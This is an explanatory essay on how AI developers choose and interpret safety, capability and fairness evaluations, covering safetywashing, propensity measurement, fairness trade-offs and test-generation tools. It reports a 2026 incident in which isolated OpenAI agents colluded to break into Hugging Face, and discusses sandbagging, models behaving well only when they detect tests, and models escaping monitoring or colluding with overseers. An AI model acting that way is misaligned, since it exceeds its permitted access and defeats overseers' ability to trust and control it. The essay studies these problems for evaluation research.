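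This view is reasonable for influence operations, which often depend on many accounts acting together and so may not show up in a test of a single conversation. It is less convincing for the model's own persuasiveness, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured by experiment. With monitoring after release, some people will already have been manipulated by the time OpenAI finds out. A reader who sees "harmful manipulation" on a company's list should check whether any test result could delay a release.

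### Agents that act together

During an evaluation in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated.

Tests of groups of agents existed by then, including the nine safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues counted. But the agents in SafeAgents, for example, were supposed to work together, and a good result on such a test doesn't show whether isolated agents would find one another and cooperate without being asked. The six popular benchmarks in the audit based on the draft EU code had no questions about collusion.

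None of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for what many copies of a model might do together, though the framework mentioned related dangers. It warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it. It also mentioned models colluding with the systems that oversee them, under the research category for undermining safeguards.

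OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the model involved because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A longer list of dangers to test for wouldn't have corrected that estimate. OpenAI has since added a test much closer to the incident. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that teams of its strongest models now try to escape its security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

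In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), focuses on monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. It does not propose new criteria for adding dangers to the framework, or restoring persuasion as a category. OpenAI has kept using the framework's levels in the meantime, and in November it rated a specialised model "Critical" for cybersecurity, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. Dangers that have no threshold now may gain one if the revision widens the list, but not if it only strengthens the safeguards.

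### Rare catastrophes and present harms

These lists reflect a dispute about which harms deserve the most attention. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

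The best argument for focusing on catastrophic dangers is that developers may not be able to learn from their mistakes. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and do better next time, but there may be no comparable chance after an engineered pandemic. OpenAI also argues that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards even though they have never happened. It says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Courts, regulators and journalists already deal with many smaller harms, while few people outside the leading companies can test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon.

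In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, argued in response that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the actual harms of systems already in use, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, and synthetic media that reproduce oppression.

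The evidence for present harms is better than the evidence for unprecedented catastrophes, because investigators can interview victims and count cases. Estimates of such catastrophes depend on judgement, and there is no record to check them against. The people who make these estimates often work for the developers, while people harmed now seldom help decide what to test for. A company that tests mainly for what a future model might do can also avoid awkward questions about what its current model is doing.

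In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that people worried more about immediate harms from AI than about existential ones. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This weakens the common complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. The finding is less informative about developers, who have a limited number of testers and may have to take them off one problem to work on another.

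A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 55% of the public and 55% of AI experts were very or extremely concerned about biased decisions by AI. Job losses concerned 56% of the public to the same degree, but only 25% of the experts.

At least part of that gap seems to be a disagreement about facts, which later employment figures could settle. Pew also asked what people expected to happen, and 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The public may also mind unemployment more, which would be a difference in values. A ranking of concerns alone doesn't show whether people disagree about facts or values, so it is a poor basis for setting weights.

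Arguments about catastrophe also mix facts and values. Suppose a developer can test for only one of two dangers, and both tests would prevent harm equally well. One danger is an attack that would kill 10 million people, and the other is bad medical advice that kills 500 people every year. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and takes priority. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it causes 100, and the medical advice takes priority. Two evaluators who choose differently because they disagree about the attack's likelihood have a factual disagreement, and at least one of them is wrong.

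They might instead agree on the likelihood but choose differently because their values differ. One may think that 10 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over centuries, because a society might never recover. The other may think that a developer owes more to people its product is already harming than to the possible victims of somebody else's crime.

To help separate disagreements about values from disagreements about likelihood, evaluators can each state how likely the attack would have to be before they put it first. Someone who counts every expected death equally should answer 1 in 20,000 a year, because at that likelihood both dangers cause 500 expected deaths a year. If both evaluators give that answer, they share the same values and should spend their time on the evidence about likelihood. If one says 1 in 1,000 and the other says 1 in a million, they weigh the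 deaths differently, and better forecasts will settle which danger comes first only if the estimated likelihood falls outside that range.

Developers and regulators could overestimate or underestimate how likely a danger is. People tend to overestimate dramatic causes of death that they hear about often, as Slovic and colleagues found with homicide, and films and news stories have made AI catastrophe easy to imagine. But people also neglect dangers they have no examples of, and there is no known case of an AI-assisted pandemic.

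## Why capability, alignment and fairness tests need different judgements

A developer that has decided to test for a danger such as manipulation must still choose which questions to ask. It can ask whether a model is able to manipulate people, whether it tends to, and whether its influence on them is acceptable. The answers can differ, because a model might be skilled at manipulation but never use it on customers. And two people who agree about everything a model does might disagree about whether pressing a smoker to quit counts as manipulation.

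*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) asks developers to run both capability evaluations, which examine whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which examine whether it has the propensity to. Researchers were already testing models for gender and racial bias. Those fairness tests most clearly require a value judgement, because a tester can know exactly how a model treats two groups without knowing whether the treatment is fair.

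| | Can it? (capability) | Will it? (alignment) | Is it acceptable? (fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator must choose | The ability, the tasks, and how much help to give the model | The situations, how common each one is, and the standard of good conduct | The groups, the treatment or error to compare, and how large a gap to tolerate |
| What a positive result proves | The model has the ability | The model does this at least sometimes in such situations | The groups differ on that measure |
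| What a negative result leaves open | The testers may have failed to bring the ability out | The model may do it rarely, or in other situations | The groups may differ on another measure |

### One success can prove an ability

In 2023 Google DeepMind used a game called "Make-me-say" to test models' ability to manipulate people. The model has to get someone who doesn't know about the game to say a particular word. A model that manages this with an unusual word has shown that it can steer a conversation without the other person noticing, even if it fails in other rounds.

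A success shows that a model has a capability only if the model couldn't easily have succeeded without it. If the task is to get another person to say a particular word, and the word is "yes", the person will probably say it anyway. A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and one that saw the answer in its training data hasn't shown that it could work it out. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when a model writes a program that breaks into a locked computer.

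Even rare successes matter if someone can keep trying. Suppose an attack that a model writes works 1% of the time, and the attacker can see whether it worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Rare successes aren't enough for a buyer. A pharmacy that wants a chatbot to spot dangerous drug interactions needs it to do so almost every time, with the prompts its own staff would write.

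Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-3, an early language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Anyone who tested it earlier would have recorded failures on problems it could solve with that prompting. Shevlane and colleagues call abilities that nobody has noticed yet a "capability overhang".

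The evaluator has to choose how hard to try to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Shevlane and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts, fine-tuning the model (training it further), and testing it both with and without extra tools. They also recommend testing throughout development, because the final version may have learned to refuse things that an earlier version would have done. A report that a model could not do a task is incomplete unless it states which prompts, fine-tuning, tools and model version were used.

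A model's tendencies can also hide its abilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Similarly, an overcautious model may withhold an answer it knows. A tester who sees only the low score can't tell whether the model was unable or reluctant to do the task. The model might even be underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging and which OpenAI has promised to study.

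Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers can apply this rule without knowing the model's tendencies. But to release such a model, they need strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from alignment tests that it will behave as intended.

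### What a clean record is worth

Propensity is a rate, so an alignment test estimates how often a model does something across a range of situations. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 opportunities to deceive a user and it never does. The true rate could still be above zero. If the model deceives users with probability *q* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

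$$(1-q)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

The evaluators can therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. If people then use the model 10 million times in the same mix of situations, there could still be up to 30,000 deceptions despite the perfect test record. To lower that limit to one deception, the evaluators would need about 30 million runs without a deception.

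Extra runs don't help with situations the evaluators left out. Suppose 1% of real conversations are with people in debt, the tests included no such people, and the model deceives them in half of those conversations. Over 10 million conversations, that adds 50,000 deceptions, which is more than the bound allowed in total.

Even when a test includes every relevant situation, the score depends on how often each one appears. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of chats about code and 40% of chats about relationships. Its overall flattery rate is 5.8% if a tenth of the test chats are about relationships, and 21% if half of them are. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise single propensity scores for this reason. A developer can lower the score without changing the model by adding chats about code.

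Shevlane and colleagues expect comprehensive alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because a model has to behave well in so many different settings. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. They recommend using AI systems to help write a wide range of test situations, and concentrating on those most likely to reveal a problem.

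One way to find such problems is a honeypot, a set-up that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. If the model misbehaves, evaluators learn what it will do in that set-up. But they can't multiply the failure rate in honeypots by the number of users to predict how much harm the model will do, because most users don't create such situations. Evaluators have to decide whether to measure how often the model misbehaves in everyday use or to search for its worst behaviour, and a developer that wants both needs two sets of test situations.

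These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model that detects an evaluation could deliberately behave well. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only about 100 of the 1,000 clean runs then provide evidence about how it behaves with real users. The upper bound rises to about 3%, so 10 million uses could include up to about 300,000 deceptions. Evaluators may not know how many tests the model recognised, so they can't make this correction reliably.

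More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Shevlane and colleagues also want researchers to study how a model produces its behaviour internally, so they don't have to rely on what it does under observation. Training a model to pass the tests makes the problem worse. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road, and suggest that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

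### Too much and too little

Evaluators who count failures also have to decide what counts as one. More of an ability doesn't usually make a model worse at a task, so testers can treat higher scores as better. But many tendencies cause trouble when a model has either too much or too little of them. For example, an investment assistant will lose its user's savings if it takes every risk and leave them uninvested if it takes none.

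Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built what they describe as the first formal framework for measuring propensities in AI around this difference. For each question, they define an "ideal band" of propensity levels within which a model is likely to succeed. The probability of success is

$$P=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *θ* is the model's level of the propensity, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper limits of the band, and *a* controls how sharply success falls at the edges. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *A* scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and at either edge the probability is about one half. If the upper limit moves to infinity, too much of the propensity is never a problem, and the formula becomes a standard model of ability in which success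 rises steadily with *θ*.

One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best for anyone who wants the most money on average. A risk-averse model chooses the first option, and a risk-seeking model chooses the third.

In another example, a model has to choose the pot with more money but is biased towards red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias makes it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. A slightly biased model could therefore have almost any failure rate, depending on how many questions of each kind it gets. The framework estimates *θ* from the answers and each question's band, so in principle the estimate should stay about the same whatever the mix.

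To test the method, the researchers instructed 12 language models to adopt different levels of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. They used easy questions so that ability would have little effect on the results. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, only four of the 12 models reached that figure. The method can therefore detect a tendency that researchers have produced, which is easier than finding one that a model hides.

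Knowing a model's propensities also helped Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predict which questions it would get right, but only slightly. On six benchmarks not designed around a propensity, it improved predictions by 0.019 for benchmarks the predictor hadn't been trained on, and by 0.0015, which could be chance, for those it had. The scale runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents that work on long tasks or deal with other people, but they haven't tested this.

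The formula doesn't set the standard of good conduct, so the evaluator has to decide whose aims define the band before anyone can estimate whether a model falls inside it. In the choice between payouts, the answer treated as right suits someone who wants to make the most money on average. Someone who needs $10 for tonight's bus home should take the certain $10, so the timid model gives that person better advice.

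Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities. They prefer the word "propensity" to "alignment" because it is less loaded. A neutral word is useful for describing how models differ, but the correct answer to each question in the battery is still the option that serves the question's stated objective, and someone had to choose that objective.

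The rules for setting the bands also leave room for disagreement. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 judged the band for each question from the written rules, without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for only 30.5% of the questions, although their upper and lower limits were both within one level for 83.2%. A model near the edge of a band could pass or fail depending on which of the two bands the evaluator used.

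The list of propensities also favours traits that researchers already study. The team chose them from psychology and earlier research on AI, and judged whether the list was comprehensive partly by whether the items appeared in recent or influential studies. It includes extraversion, hedonism and narcissism but has no separate entry for sycophancy or resistance to shutdown, although agreeableness and the need for power come close. An evaluator who treated the list as complete would still be starting from what psychologists have found worth measuring in people.

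### Safety scores that follow general ability

Evaluators who set out to measure conduct can end up measuring ability instead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how often this happens. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed. They arranged every safety score so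 that higher meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
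| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

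For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability and training compute. These benchmarks lack discriminant validity, a term Salaudeen and colleagues borrow from psychology, because they fail to separate qualities that are supposed to be distinct.

More capable models did better on ETHICS, which mainly tests knowledge, but worse on the sycophancy benchmark, which tests how models tend to behave. A developer could therefore publish rising ETHICS scores while its models became more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues offer this contrast between knowledge and behaviour only tentatively. They think intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate with capability, and want developers of new safety tests to calculate and report that correlation.

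Ren and colleagues' results for BBQ show why they distrust intuition. All the benchmark's questions are about stereotypes, but the clear ones, whose answers are in the text, mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ's developers included them as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, whose answers are not in the text. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

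The scoring formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if the answers it is 70% sure of are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. A model that is 50% sure of every yes-or-no answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0 scored by a model that is always certain and always right. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

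A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether it repeats medical misconceptions, even if every improvement in general ability also reduces them. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with how safety researchers spend their time, and argue that they should favour problems that better models won't solve anyway. But an evaluator deciding whether to release or buy a model would be wrong to drop a relevant test because of its correlation.

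A low correlation does not guarantee that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that produced random scores would also have one. Discrim-Eval's correlation is 0.33, but with 26 models, sampling error alone means the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The strong correlations are less uncertain, but they may not hold among models of similar ability.

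The sign of the correlation also matters. WMDP scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as those of any benchmark in the table, but negatively, because WMDP tests knowledge and gives a better score for fewer correct answers. Ren and colleagues don't consider it prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score by making its model generally more capable. But a good score is evidence of what the model knows, not of how it would use that knowledge.

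Later results fit the view that many aspects of safety don't simply improve with ability. Li and colleagues compared four safety benchmarks for agents and found that they didn't rank models similarly, as they would have if all four had closely followed general ability in the same direction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1 leaned towards taking risks when they had no special instructions. The much weaker Llama 3.2 leaned that way more strongly, while Llama 3.3 leaned towards avoiding risks. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these don't suggest that caution rises steadily with ability.

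### Equal treatment by which measure?

A fairness test can accurately measure how a model treats different people without showing whether that treatment is fair. Discrim-Eval asks models to make decisions about people who differ in age, gender or race, such as whether to approve an organ transplant. If the test finds that a model favours 30-year-olds over 80-year-olds, doctors could accept that result and still disagree about whether age is a legitimate reason.

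Even people who agree that two groups deserve equal treatment have to decide what should be equal. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who would fail to repay, and refuses everyone the model flags. For each group of applicants, the bank can calculate four quantities:

- **Base rate (*p*).** The share of the group who would fail to repay.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV).** Of the people the model flags, the share who would fail to repay.
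- **False negative rate (FNR).** Of the people who would fail to repay, the share the model misses.
- **False positive rate (FPR).** Of the people who would repay, the share the model wrongly flags.

These quantities constrain one another. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so

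$$N(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}=Np\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

Dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives a relation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used to show that common standards of fairness can conflict:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. The next table shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants.

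| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| FNR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The bank can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups and that the model catches the same share of bad loans in each. But applicants who would have repaid are four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, as one of those refused in group A could truthfully reply.

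The bank could bring group A's false positive rate down to 0.05, but it would have to give up one of the other equalities. If it kept PPV at 0.80 in both groups, the model would miss 80% of the bad loans in group A, compared with 20% in group B. If it kept FNR at 0.20, PPV in group A would rise to 0.94, so a flag would be stronger evidence against an applicant from group A than against one from group B. This second option would also require a model more accurate for group A than the present one.

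Better data can reduce the harm. If the bank improved the model until PPV was 0.95 and FNR was 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%. Far fewer people would be wrongly refused, but people in group A who would have repaid would still be four times as likely to be refused as those in group B. Data can also show whether the base rates are right. Perhaps group A fails to repay more often because the bank has been charging it higher interest, in which case the bank could change the base rate.

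Data cannot settle which kind of equality the bank should require. Equal false positive rates protect people who would have repaid, and the case for them is strongest when a refusal does serious damage and is hard to reverse. Equal PPV matters more when staff treat a flag as equally strong evidence for everyone and act on it in the same way. An evaluator who reports only one of these measures has favoured one kind of equality, perhaps without noticing. Reporting all four quantities for each group at least lets applicants see what the bank has chosen.

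### Values in capability tests

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) compare AI benchmarks with human intelligence tests and argue that capability tests also involve value judgements. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a person or a model intelligent describes what they can do and also praises it, so anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which abilities deserve praise.

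The purpose of a test affects which judgements it needs. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first intelligence test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties. Schools in Britain later used such tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. Sorting children this way can make a test seem more accurate than it is. If high scorers get better teaching, they will do better later, and the test will appear to have predicted it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar risk in AI, where money and effort go to the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks, so those kinds improve faster than the alternatives.

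Psychologists have tried to avoid the choice by using statistics. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he estimated a hidden common factor, *g*, to explain this. Ren and colleagues similarly reduced 12 benchmarks to one score for model ability. But someone still has to choose which tests to include. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that defining the average capabilities of leading models would take many such judgement calls.

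Benchmark developers can be open about these choices. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages eight tasks into a single score that is supposed to track progress towards general-purpose understanding. HELM, a later benchmark, instead tests language models on uses that its developers consider socially important. It measures several qualities besides accuracy, and its developers acknowledge what is missing. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer this approach because users can see and dispute the values behind the selection.

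Their objection succeeds against broad claims about ability, because "this model is more intelligent than that one" depends as much on someone's priorities as "this model is fairer than that one" does. It is much weaker against narrow claims, such as the claim that a model can break into a particular computer within a day using a stated set of tools. The decision to test this reflects somebody's values, but the computer's owner and a thief would agree on whether the model got in. Salaudeen and colleagues would call this a criterion, which testers can observe directly, whereas intelligence is a construct.

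Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li allow for this kind of neutrality. They say that once researchers have settled the background questions, such as which tasks to include, they should assess the research only by how well it gets at the truth. That applies to alignment and fairness too, since a false positive rate of 20% is a fact regardless of anyone's opinion of it. But while the owner who asked whether the model could break in now has an answer, a regulator who asked whether the bank's model was fair, and learns that the false positive rates are 20% and 5%, still has to make the decision that prompted the question. The distinction therefore holds for narrow abilities but mostly disappears for broad ones.

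Values affect even a narrow capability test when the model fails it, because testers have to decide when to stop trying. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on the argument from inductive risk, which holds that the consequences of being wrong should influence how much evidence people demand. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who stop after 100 attempts have a 37% chance of missing this ability, and those who stop after 500 have less than a 1% chance. Testers can reasonably stop after 100 failures if the task is writing a sonnet, but a developer should keep trying for much longer before reporting that a model can't design a pathogen.

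## Tools that widen the list of things to test

People who list their criteria from memory leave out about half of the ones they care about, and reviewers seldom notice what is missing. Psychologists have tested simple instructions that help people remember more. Computer scientists have built software that suggests topics to test and, more recently, AI systems that write and run tests with little human help.

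### Prompts for people

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) followed up their 2008 experiments by asking people why they had missed so many objectives. Ninety-four students listed what mattered to them in choosing a poster, then ticked objectives on a list of 36. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation for what they had missed, 49% said they had concentrated on too few aspects of the decision, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

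People aren't always right about why they forget things, so the researchers also reanalysed their earlier data, sorting each master list into four categories. In one experiment, participants thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. If they had remembered all four categories equally well, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. This comparison exaggerates how narrowly people think, because the researchers ranked each person's categories after seeing the results, so some of the gap would have appeared by chance.

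Category headings may help people think of more objectives. In one study, twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. After seeing headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added an average of 4.5 more, which they rated nearly as important as their original ones. But some of the increase may have come from having a second try at the list.

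A second experiment therefore gave some of its 158 MBA students headings from the start. Others saw four example objectives, and the rest had only blank lines.

| Instructions for choosing a business school | Objectives listed | Relevant objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.5 | 10.8 |

Students who were given headings wrote longer lists but missed just as many objectives, apparently because they had only described the same concerns in more detail. Students who saw examples missed more. This fits earlier research on memory, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. An evaluator who opens a planning meeting by mentioning jailbreaks and bias as examples may get a worse list than one who gives no examples.

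In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. Each student then received one of six prompts to add more. Five of the prompts began by warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Prompt | Objectives added | Students who added any |
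|---|---|---|
| No warning, "review your list" | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning and four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made a large difference, while adding headings to it made a small one that could be due to chance. Asking for more objectives also produced more, and students rated the added ones almost as important as the original ones, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9.

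List length is an imperfect measure of success. The headings in the second experiment made lists longer without filling the gaps in them, and someone who has to add nine objectives can do so by splitting existing ones, which may also inflate their weight. Even after the most successful prompts, people who saw the master list still recognised many objectives they had left out.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list alone, then try to double its length, then use headings, and look at any ready-made list last. Groups should combine their members' lists before discussing them, because hearing others' ideas can distract people from their own. A team planning an AI evaluation could do all this in an afternoon.

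Whoever chooses the headings for a list of tests still influences what goes on it. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) describes a study in which planning sessions that used a sustainability vocabulary produced more concrete sustainability requirements than sessions without one. The paper suggests breaking down other broad goals similarly, such as fairness into gender, profession and ethnicity. This should help with any goal that somebody has already named, but people using a fairness vocabulary are unlikely to think of testing whether a model flatters its users.

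### A grid of abilities and tests

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), arranges possible tests in a grid. The rows are ten language abilities, including vocabulary, negation, fairness, the order of events and handling typos. The columns are three types of test. The examples below come from tests of sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral.

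| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | It calls the sentence negative |
| Invariance | Changes something that shouldn't matter | Replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Its verdict changes |
| Directional expectation | Adds something with a predictable effect | Adds "You are lame" to the tweet | It rates the tweet as more positive |

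Testers can turn a sentence into a template with blanks for the noun or verb, which software fills in to make hundreds of test cases. Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misclassified the sentiment of at least 90% of sentences like "awful, but it wasn't", although standard benchmarks suggested that models were as accurate as people at classifying sentiment. These models are now very old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

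In one study, a team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively found new faults using CheckList. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Finding more bugs is better evidence that a tool helps than listing more topics, because a bug shows that a test was worth running.

A tester can see at once which of the grid's 30 cells are empty, but a missing row is much harder to notice, as the fault-tree experiments would suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their list of abilities is a starting point and that users should add others specific to their task, but users have to think of those themselves.

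### Suggestions from a language model

Weaver, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, helps testers find new rows. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, developed it because testers who find one problem tend to keep looking for similar ones. It works in four steps:

1. The tester types a seed concept, such as "online toxicity".
2. The software inserts the seed into 25 standard prompts and sends them to a language model. They ask for types of online toxicity, its causes, its consequences, the motives behind it and so on. The relations come from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge.
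3. The software does the same with the model's answers, building a tree of around 500 concepts. One branch for online toxicity is "spreading misinformation".
4. The tester sees a selection of about ten concepts, opens any of them to see more, adds or deletes concepts, and chooses which to test.

The selection has to be varied but still relevant. Weaver looks for the set *S* of *k* concepts with the highest value of

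$$\sum_{\text{pairs }i,j\,\in\,S} d_{ij}\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i\,\in\,S} v_i$$

where *d* is the distance in meaning between two concepts, *v* is a concept's relevance to the seed, and *α* sets how much relevance counts compared with variety.

Suppose a pharmacy chain enters "advice about medicines" and *k* is 2. The candidates are children's doses (relevance 0.9), adults' doses (0.8), drug interactions (0.7) and parking (0.1). The two kinds of dose are 0.1 apart, and drug interactions are 0.5 from each. Parking is 0.9 from children's doses and 0.8 from the other two. The table shows the three pairs that can be selected.

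| Pair | Distance | Total relevance | Score, *α* = 0.5 | Score, *α* = 1 | Score, *α* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses and parking | 0.9 | 1.0 | **1.4** | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Children's doses and drug interactions | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | **2.1** | 8.5 |
| Children's doses and adults' doses | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 1.8 | **8.6** |

If *α* is too low, the tool recommends parking, and if it is too high, the tool recommends two versions of the same idea. Whoever sets *α* therefore makes a choice about scope for the tester.

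Comparing every possible set of ten concepts would take too long, so Weaver starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one with the lowest score. A concept's score is *α* times its relevance, plus the sum of its distances from the other concepts still in the set. With *α* at 1, adults' doses have the lowest score (2.2), so Weaver removes them first. Without them, children's doses score 2.3, drug interactions 2.0 and parking 1.8, so Weaver removes parking next. This leaves the best pair, but on a longer list this method may miss the best set.

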